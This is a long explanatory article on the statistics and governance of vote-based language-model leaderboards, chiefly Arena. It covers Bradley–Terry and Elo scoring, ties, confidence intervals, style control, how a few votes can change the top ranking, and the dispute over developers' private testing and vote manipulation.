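The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. It equals 1 when the votes are unrelated and m when they always match. If raters have two options and use them about equally, ρ is close to kappa. With the agreement seen among InstructGPT's raters, kappa would be 0.45, and three votes per prompt would give a design effect of 1.9. The shop's 1,500 votes on 500 messages would carry about as much information as 790 independent votes, and detecting a 52% win rate would take about 9,300 votes.

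An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the votes on each message and then calculating the standard error from the 500 averages. The same problem arises when one person votes on many messages, because that person's habits affect all those votes.

### One number for each model

The shop has only two versions to compare, so a win rate is enough. A leaderboard of 100 models has 4,950 possible pairs, many of which will have few or no votes. Ranking the models by their overall win rates would be unfair, because some will have faced weaker opponents.

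The Bradley–Terry model solves this by assuming that odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a single number θ for each model can describe every pair:

log(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = θ_A − θ_B

Solving for P(A beats B) gives the formula Frick and colleagues used to predict the winner for each prompt, except that here each model has a single score for all prompts.

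The scores come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of θ that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If w_ij is the number of times model i beat model j, a computer maximises

the sum over all pairs of w_ij × log P(i beats j)

The maximum-likelihood scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose three models are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 70 times. The best fit puts A 0.417 above B and B 0.417 above C. It predicts 60.3 wins for A against B and 69.7 against C, which add up to A's actual 130 wins.

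This is the same calculation as a logistic regression in which each vote is a row of data, with +1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) adds an optional penalty on large scores, which helps when votes are scarce. Without the penalty, a model that has won every vote would have no finite score, because raising its score always makes the observed votes more probable.

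Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, because some comparisons reduce the uncertainty more. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this as survey statisticians do for uneven samples, by weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being shown. The weights stop the most frequently shown pairs from dominating the fit, which matters because the Bradley–Terry model is only approximate. If the model were exactly right, the weights would not change the expected result.

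Leaderboards usually report scores on a scale where

difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

A 55% win rate means odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and a lead of 35 points.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 35 | 55.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The 400 applies to base-10 logarithms, so a program that fits θ with natural logarithms must multiply by about 174 instead. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the operators also fix one model's score as a reference point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena set Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B to 1,114.

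### Why Arena gave up Elo

The 400-point scale comes from the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, and many people still call Arena's scores Elo ratings. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating.

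The order of the games therefore affects the ratings. If two models start at 1000 with K = 32 and each beats the other once, the winner of the first game rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. The first winner is now the favourite, so when it loses the second game, it loses slightly more than the 16 points it gained. It finishes about 3 points behind, even though both models have one win and one loss. *Blog posts*, a series on Arena's rating system, describes a demonstration in which Arena's ratings shifted substantially when its matches were replayed in reverse order.

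Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a rating updated this way never settles on a fixed value. That is useful in chess, where players improve and decline, but a date-stamped version of a language model is supposed to stay the same. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues switched Arena to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once, which made the scores more stable and the confidence intervals more precise.

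A study described in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) favored Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, which gave the most consistent results when some models had far more comparisons than others. Bradley–Terry could make a newcomer look too strong. The study also found that Elo's rankings depended heavily on the settings users chose. A newcomer's score is less reliable, but evaluators can show this with a confidence interval instead of changing the rating system.

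### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. Huang and colleagues describe how Arena handles them: it counts each win or loss as two games with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. A tie therefore counts as half a win for each model.

Dropping ties can give a very different score from counting them as half-wins. With 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, counting ties as half-wins gives a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Dropping them leaves 30 wins out of 40, a win rate of 75% and a lead of 191 points. Each figure is correct under its own rule, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing which rule was used.

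Counting ties as half-wins also treats each tie as evidence that the models are equally good, but some ties happen only because the prompt was easy. A strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of Australia correctly, and a visitor who calls that a tie has learned little about how the models differ.

Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third outcome. If d is the difference between the two models' scores, the three probabilities are in the proportions

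A wins : B wins : tie = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

where ν measures how readily voters call a tie. In the example, d is the logarithm of 3 and ν is 3.46, which reproduces the 30%, 10% and 60% exactly. Ties become rarer as the models move apart, and the fit can separate how often voters call ties from how strongly they prefer one model when they do choose. This matters on Arena, where 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties in the records up to August 2024, according to Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

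### Confidence intervals and ranks

The bootstrap is the easiest way to find a confidence interval for a score. A program draws votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as were recorded, and then refits all the scores. It does both steps perhaps a thousand times, and each model's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores. If several votes share a prompt, the program should draw whole prompts with all their votes, or the interval will be too narrow.

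Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with "sandwich" standard errors, which come from a formula that still works in large samples when the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right. They chose the sandwich intervals because these were narrower in large samples. The current code, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also uses a formula instead of the bootstrap. This change and other improvements made the code more than 30 times faster.

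Arena's votes vary more than independent votes would. Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times the expected variance in the records up to August 2024, and 1.13 times in a smaller release from 2025. Some of the excess may reflect flaws in the Bradley–Terry model. A confidence interval that assumed independent votes and a correct model would have been about 24% too narrow on the earlier data.

Arena's overall ranking for the week of August 31 to September 6, 2026, reported by 凤凰网科技, shows how little a small lead can mean. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its high setting, was second with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. A two-point lead gives Fable 5 a 50.3% chance of winning, or about 503 wins in 1,000 comparisons if ties count as half. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference has a margin of

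√(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points

so Fable 5 could be anywhere from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead. Confirming a true win rate of 50.3% with direct comparisons would take more than 200,000 votes. Fable 5 also cost twice as much per token, which would matter more to most buyers.

A plain list of ranks hides this uncertainty. Arena's *Ranking method* therefore gives each model a rank spread as well as its position by score:

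best rank = 1 + the number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512. No model's interval lay entirely above it, so its best rank was 1. Five of the other models in the top ten had upper limits above 1502, so its worst rank was at least 6. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was eighth with 1494 ± 9. Its interval reached 1503 and overlapped those of all the models above it, so its best rank was also 1, mostly because it had only 5,125 votes.

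These intervals are wider than necessary for comparing a single pair of models. If two models each have a margin of 5 points, their intervals stop overlapping when the gap passes 10, but a gap of about 7 is enough to be significant in a direct test of the difference. The extra width is sensible on a leaderboard, because readers compare many pairs at once and some gaps will look large by chance.

### Checking the scores as votes arrive

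An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator calculates it once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. But people check leaderboards every day, and a developer may stop a test as soon as its model is clearly ahead. With repeated checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value rises above 5%.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times as results came in. Methods designed for a 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the runs.

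Anytime-valid methods keep the error rate at 5% no matter how often anyone checks the results. Khosravi and Huo use one that works like a series of bets. In the shop's test, an imaginary gambler could start with one unit of money and bet 20% of the current total on the new version before each decisive vote. Each win multiplies the total by 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check after every vote and stop when the total reaches 20 units. If the new version's true win rate is 60%, this takes roughly 150 votes.

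Khosravi and Huo average over several stake sizes because nobody knows the best one beforehand. They also have to correct for comparing many pairs of models. Six models allow 30 statements like "A is better than B", so a simple correction would require 600 units of evidence for each statement instead of 20. Their method never needs more than 600 and sometimes needs less, because it rules out whole orderings of the models. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

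Their ranks apply to models that all answer the same test items, not to pairwise votes. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) presents another method for fixed tests, which limits the chance of reporting any false difference between two models. For pairwise votes, Khosravi and Huo point to earlier work by Gu and colleagues, which tests each ordered pair separately with the simple correction. None of these methods protects against changes in who votes or what they ask.

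### Style control

A longer answer with headings and bold text may win votes that a plainer answer with the same content would lose. Style control estimates this effect by adding differences in style to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. The fit estimates the γs, which are the same for all models, together with the models' scores, the θs. The θs then rank the models as if their answers had matched in style.

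Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is a log-odds of 0.41 and a lead of 70 points. Its answers are always longer, and in the regression this extra length accounts for 0.25 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.16 reflects everything else and corresponds to a style-controlled lead of about 27 points, or a win rate of 54%.

When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the adjustment on Arena in August 2024, response length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Automatic judges need a similar correction for length.

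Style control adjusts for length regardless of why the longer answer won. If it won because it covered a question that the shorter answer left out, the adjustment removes some credit that the model deserved. The uncorrected score is the better guide to what voters chose, while the corrected score is the better guide to whether a model would keep its lead over an answer with the same length and formatting.

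Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting these votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when the earlier replies in the chat came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a term to the regression for each of these biases.

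These comparisons also produce no ties, because Arena discards the vote when a visitor skips. If visitors skip when they see no difference, the new votes will make gaps between models look larger than Arena's usual votes would, for the same reason that dropping ties does.

### Where one score per model fails

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that two language models' results against other opponents determine how often one beats the other. Bakshi and colleagues tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models and found that it fails for closely related ones.

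Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against Llama 3 8B. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 points on the 400-point scale.

To measure the effect across all the models, the researchers added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (θ_A − θ_B)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relatives.

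| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

When people vote between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of the higher-scored version winning are 1.37 times what the scores predict. A predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

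This is probably because similar answers are easier to compare. If two replies are nearly identical but one has the wrong returns deadline, most people who notice will choose the other. If the replies differ in tone, length and content, the choice depends more on taste. Suppose a voter's opinion of each answer is the model's true quality plus random noise with variance σ². The difference between the two opinions then has noise with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two noise terms. Related models share many quirks, so ρ is high, much of the noise cancels, and the better model wins more reliably.

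The data partly fit this account. Pairs of models with more similar wording had more decisive votes, and wording explained nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 release, but not in the older data. Two checks also ruled out some differences in timing. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other showed no effect, and comparing models only with opponents from the same week left the multiplier for versions at 1.36.

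The size of the effect depends a good deal on how ties are counted. Related models tie more often, and two versions of the same model tie in 44% of votes. Voters seem either to see no difference between close relatives or to agree on which is better. Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, instead of dropping them lowers the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19 for versions and from 1.26 to 1.10 for sizes. The smaller 2025 release gave multipliers between 1.15 and 1.24 with ties dropped, but the interval for each kind of relative reached or nearly reached 1.

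Correcting for family relationships barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The average score moved by 2.2 points, and no model's score moved by more than 8. Bakshi and colleagues also could not show that a correction learned on old models improves the predicted win rates for new ones.

Developers comparing a new version of a model with the old one should have people compare the two directly, even if both already have scores on a leaderboard. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate with a typical error of 3 points. Using votes against other opponents instead left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many votes the researchers added, because the scoring formula was wrong for that pair.

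### How a few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change a ranking. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. They confirmed every change they report by refitting, but their search might miss a smaller set that would also change the ranking.

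Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) was enough to change which model ranked first. The two votes were GPT-4-1106-preview's losses to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Without them, GPT-4-1106-preview moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

Upsets have a large influence on scores because a vote affects the fit in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

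Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the question to added or reversed votes. They used a set of the same size, and also studied the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place. There they looked for a simple swap and for a much stricter result, in which the lower model's whole confidence interval moved above the other's.

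| Change to the 57,477 votes | To change first place | To swap 22nd and 23rd | To swap them with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove votes | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Reverse votes | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Add votes | 9 | 2 or 3 | 26 to 39 |

The numbers for added votes depend on how freely the researchers could choose the results. Across seven datasets, the stricter criterion took about 13 times as many changes on average, and in several cases no change within the limit of 5% of the data was enough. The intervals are approximate and leave out some sources of error, such as several votes depending on the same prompt. The two studies also report different figures for first place, with two removals in one and five in the other. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set, so both figures are best read as upper limits on the number of removals needed.

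Removing an entire model had wider effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena data and its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one by 10 places. The scores of models that rarely meet depend on shared opponents, so removing a shared opponent can alter many comparisons.

The rankings are less uncertain than these tiny percentages make them seem. Suppose A beats B by 5,150 votes to 4,850. The lead is 300 votes and its standard error is 100, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Removing 100 votes at random would take about 52 from A and 48 from B, and the lead would hardly change. But removing 301 of A's wins and none of B's, which is 3% of the votes, would put B ahead.

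Collecting more votes doesn't protect a lead against this kind of removal. With a million votes split in the same proportion, the lead is 30 standard errors, but deleting 3% of the votes in the same one-sided way still reverses it. A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary across random samples of votes. Worst-case removal deletes the votes that most support the lead, so its result depends on how large the lead is relative to the number of votes.

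Two targeted removals were enough to change the top model on Arena, but random removals usually left it in place. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of Arena's votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 runs, and when they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. On every other dataset they tested, randomly removing 1% of the votes never changed the leader. When they ranked the models by confidence intervals instead of scores alone, it took 29 targeted removals to change which models shared first place on Arena.

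The headline result is unsurprising because the top models are nearly tied. A model that wins 50.3% of its comparisons with a rival leads by about 6 votes in every 1,000, so removing a few of its wins is enough to reverse the order. On a leaderboard with dozens of models, most votes involve other pairs, so those few wins are an even smaller share of the total. When the leader changes this easily, the rank spread would usually show it as tied.

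MT-Bench's ranking was more robust, changing only after 92 of its 3,355 votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used expert judges and carefully designed prompts. Those may have helped, but MT-Bench also had only six models, so the gaps between neighbouring models could easily have been larger. Careless voters can't fully explain fragile rankings. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games was enough to change the top team, even though the winner of a game isn't a matter of opinion.

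The method is still useful for finding votes that deserve a second look, especially strange losses to very weak models. But deleting votes only because they are influential would bias the ranking, since some upsets are genuine. Operators should exclude votes based on how people cast them, such as with a meaningless prompt, and apply the same rule to every vote, whichever model it favours.

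## Public leaderboards built on votes

Unlike the shop, which has no reason to fool itself about which version of its assistant is better, a company on a public leaderboard gains from a flattering result. It also decides which models to submit and when. Leaderboard operators therefore need rules about testing and publication as well as a sound way to calculate scores. People have long disputed Arena's rules, partly because the AI industry and the press take its ranking seriously.

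### One model's path through Arena

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a developer with three candidate versions of a new model to submit all three before releasing any, to find out which one visitors prefer. Arena gives each version an anonymous label and includes it in ordinary comparisons. Every comparison must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% must be between two public models. Unreleased models could therefore appear in up to 80% of comparisons and write up to 40% of the answers.

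Each test continues until the score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model off the site. It also shares conversations from the test, after removing personal data, to help the developer improve its models.

The developer now releases the version it likes best. A model qualifies for the public ranking if people can download its weights, reach it through a paid API, or use it in a public service such as ChatGPT. A developer can launch a model on Arena first if it publicly promises a general release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hold back the score. If the votes were cast before the release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has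 enough new votes. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days.

Arena usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing in a comparison, but it shows new and leading models more often. It may retire a model that is no longer available, that has a newer version, or that models from several companies beat on both price and score. Arena stops collecting votes on retired models and adds them to a public list.

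The minimum of 1,000 votes gives only a rough score. Against evenly matched opponents, and without ties, the standard error on Arena's scale is

347 / √n

points, where n is the number of votes. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes, or a 95% margin of about 22. In the ranking from early September 2026, only 13 points separated first place from eighth, so a model with the minimum number of votes could easily land several places too high or too low.

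### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They studied 243 public models from 42 developers, using records of about two million comparisons. Several of the researchers, including Singh and Nan, work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and explains that the project grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models. Arena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (LMArena), accepting some of the recommendations but disputing most of the main claims.

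The best-known claim is that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. From January to March, the researchers used a program to collect 5,864 comparisons and prompt each model for its name. Arena discards votes when a response reveals which model produced it, so these prompts should not have affected the ranking. The researchers also found 10 private variants from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

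Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its developer. Some of the attributions to Meta depend on only one or two answers, and several of Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another model, gave ChatGPT as the answer. But most of Meta's variants gave Meta or Llama as the answer many times, and Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

Singh and colleagues called multiple private tests an unstated privilege of preferred companies. LMArena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Large laboratories, it said, submit more because they build more. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Yet in the same reply LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that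 everyone may test several variants. The general rules were evidently public, but a developer reading them in 2024 might not have realised that it could enter a dozen versions and publish one score.

Private testing was also a large part of the site's work. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and over 400 public models by the time visitors had cast three million votes.

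### Who gets the comparisons and the data

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. In their sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was in 34 of 100 comparisons on its busiest day, and a Google test model was in 52 of 152. The highest figure for a model from Reka, a small company, was 5 of 151. Comparing each company's highest daily rate exaggerates the gap, because a company with many models has more chances at an unusually high count, but chance can't explain a difference between 3% and 34%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. GPT-4.5 was also one day old at the time, and LMArena gives new models extra comparisons.

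When Arena fits scores, it weights comparisons in a way that largely corrects for how often each pair of models appears. Models with more comparisons still get more precise scores, and their developers get more data. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt visitors send to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the conversations involving them. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

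The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.8% to 41 models with fully open licences. LMArena objected that the 8.8% figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share for open models at 40.9%. The paper's two figures add up to 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's number, so the two sides disagree mostly about which models count as open.

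To find out what a developer could gain from the data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
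| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper calls the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% a relative gain of 112%. Cohere's *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the gains as "20-30%", apparently meaning percentage points. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and an automatic judge, so the result doesn't represent Arena, where people vote. This is correct, and the 112% is not a gain on the leaderboard. But Arena-Hard is designed to predict Arena's ranking, so a model that gains a lot there would probably also gain some with voters.

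What the model learned is less clear. The researchers take the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a sign that the model adapted to Arena without improving in general. But training on Arena conversations might also have made it better at answering people in general, which a multiple-choice test would hardly detect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the three versions using prompts and raters from outside Arena.

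### Retired models

Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues reported that 205 of the 243 public models had been "silently" retired. They included a model in that count if it averaged ten or fewer comparisons between March 3 and April 23, 2025. The 205 seems to include models whose retirement Arena had announced. In the paper's own breakdown, 80% of proprietary models and about 88% of open ones were inactive, or about 205 in total, and about 38 of those were on the official list. That leaves roughly 167 models, still most of the leaderboard, that became inactive without notice. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

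Retiring models can affect scores when visitors' questions change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 would get little credit for that skill. The weights used in scoring can't correct this, because the votes that would show its strength were never cast.

Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model D beat model B only 10% of the time on the first task but 80% of the time on the second. When they retired D before the second task became common, all four models ranked differently than they would have if D had stayed. Real models' results probably reverse much less sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but provides little evidence of how much it distorts Arena's. Singh and colleagues also warn that retirements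 could split the models into groups with no comparisons between them, which would make scores from different groups impossible to compare. They don't show that this has happened, and votes from before a retirement still connect old models to newer ones.

### What the best of N variants gains

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 (+21/−22) and the other 1069 (+19/−23), with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the intervals overlap and that such a difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, because the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so two identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time.

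But ordinary noise is enough to give a developer an advantage if it can publish the higher score and discard the lower one. With N equally good variants, the expected gain from luck is

σ × E(N)

where σ is the standard error of one score and E(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | E(N) | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
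|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Ties may explain why this figure is slightly lower. If 35% of votes were ties and counted as half-wins, the expected gain would be 11.5 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case because they replace E(N) with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high when N is this small. A 14-point lead means winning only 52% of comparisons, but near the top of the leaderboard it can move a model up several places.

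The paper's headline gains are much larger and inconsistent with each other. Its summary of findings reports that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but a later passage gives a gain of about 50 for 20 variants. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, quotes the claim as 100 points for 20 variants, so the 100 is probably left over from an earlier version.

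These figures are larger mainly because the simulated variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the expected lead of the best-scoring variant over the average one becomes

√(τ² + σ²) × E(N)

The result depends heavily on τ, which the researchers chose. Arena raises the same objection in its response. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires observed scores with a standard deviation of about 27, and gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65. The only real evidence in the paper is one pair of different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. This suggests that differences of tens of points do occur, but one pair can't establish how widely variants usually differ.

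LMArena's other objection is that the simulation mixes luck with real differences. Suppose τ is 20 and each of 50 variants gets 3,000 votes. The winner will score about 47 points above the average variant, but only about 4 of those points come from luck. The other 43 reflect a real preference for that variant among LMArena's visitors, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

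That is a reasonable defence of testing, but the ranking may still be unfair. If a rival has equally good variants but can test only one on Arena, it will finish 47 points behind on average. The developer may also have gained its higher score by sacrificing something Arena's visitors don't notice, such as accuracy on long documents.

### What votes after release can correct

LMArena says that the effect of luck quickly disappears as new votes come in. New votes don't favour the chosen variant, because the developer picked it before anyone cast them. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the remaining gain from luck is

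initial gain × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

If a model starts with a 14-point gain and 3,000 votes from before its release, about 8 points of the gain remain after 2,000 new votes, and 1.4 after 27,000. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the gain immediately.

In its reply, LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 policy applies the label to any model that Arena tested before its release. But it no longer specifies how many new votes a model needs to lose the label, so readers can't tell how much luck might still affect the score when Arena removes it.

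The 43 points in the example remain after new votes come in, because they measure a real preference among Arena's visitors. A developer also keeps the prompts it collected during its tests, and new votes don't give other developers the same number of attempts.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta took second place on Arena with what its announcement called an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. People could download only a different version, which came 32nd when Arena ranked it. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters.

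Luck can't account for a fall of 30 places, because choosing the best of 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, would add only about 13 points to the score. The votes for the experimental version may have been sincere, but they were not a reliable guide to the model people could use. More votes would only have made the experimental version's score more precise.

Under the current policy, if the released model differs from the one Arena tested, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. A developer can still tune a model to Arena's voters, but it has to release that model to everyone. Its customers then get the long answers and emoji too, which gives the developer a reason not to overdo them.

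### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and the policy of April 2026 fully adopts one of them.

| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena sends private results only to the developer, who can also withdraw a model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit; developers can test as many as Arena has room for |
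| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Retirement depends on availability, newer versions, price and score |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Mostly equal chances, with more comparisons for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The sampling rule partly explains why some models are shown more often than others, since new models have the most uncertain scores. Leading models often have plenty of votes already, so showing them more often helps visitors who want good answers more than it improves the ranking.

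Publishing every private score might discourage developers from testing early versions, because a bad result could embarrass them, and it would show rivals what they were working on. A smaller step, which Singh and colleagues also suggest, would be to publish the number of variants a developer tested before each release. Readers could then estimate how much of a preliminary score might be due to luck. They would treat the score of one of 27 variants differently from that of the only variant tested, without having to see the other 26 scores.

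### Dishonest votes

Developers can influence their scores through the models they submit, but voters can also cheat. Someone who recognises a model from its answers can vote for it every time, whatever the quality. If such voters cast 2% of the votes on an otherwise average model, its win rate rises from 50% to 51%, which is worth about 7 points. Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found voting sites easy to manipulate this way. They didn't look for it on Arena because they lacked the raw voting records. They warn that developers know the labels of their own anonymous models and when the tests begin, which could make cheating easier.

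Arena's defences include checks that a visitor is human, limits on votes from one network address, and software that looks for suspicious voting patterns. None of these stops every bad voter, and an early test missed 12 of 25.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena began as a university project and is now a company. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses visitors' votes and conversations to give developers and other businesses detailed analysis of model performance. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. The company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January and another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October.

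Arena's revenue is less secure than it might appear from those figures. Its chief executive acknowledges in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) that customers pay for what they use and that the income isn't recurring. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that revenue grows with the number of comparisons, votes and prompts a customer runs. Yupp, a rival, also offered people free access to models and sold evaluations to laboratories. It attracted more than 1.3 million users but closed in March 2026 (IT之家, *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币*, 2026).

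Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This doesn't show that any customer has bought a better position, which would be hard to arrange openly because the ranking depends on visitors' votes. A more realistic concern is that Arena may have a financial reason to reject one of its critics' main proposals, a strict limit on private variants, since the limit could reduce its income if customers pay by volume. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* raises a related worry, that developers have a growing incentive to tune unreleased models to Arena's voters, which could make the ranking a poorer guide to ordinary use.

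Arena replies that it is a neutral third party and that the world needs one. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* adds that only votes cast without knowing the models' names count towards the official ranking, and that the business depends on customers' trust. On tuning, Arena's operators told critics in 2025 that it is good to help models suit the preferences of millions of people, according to The Decoder.

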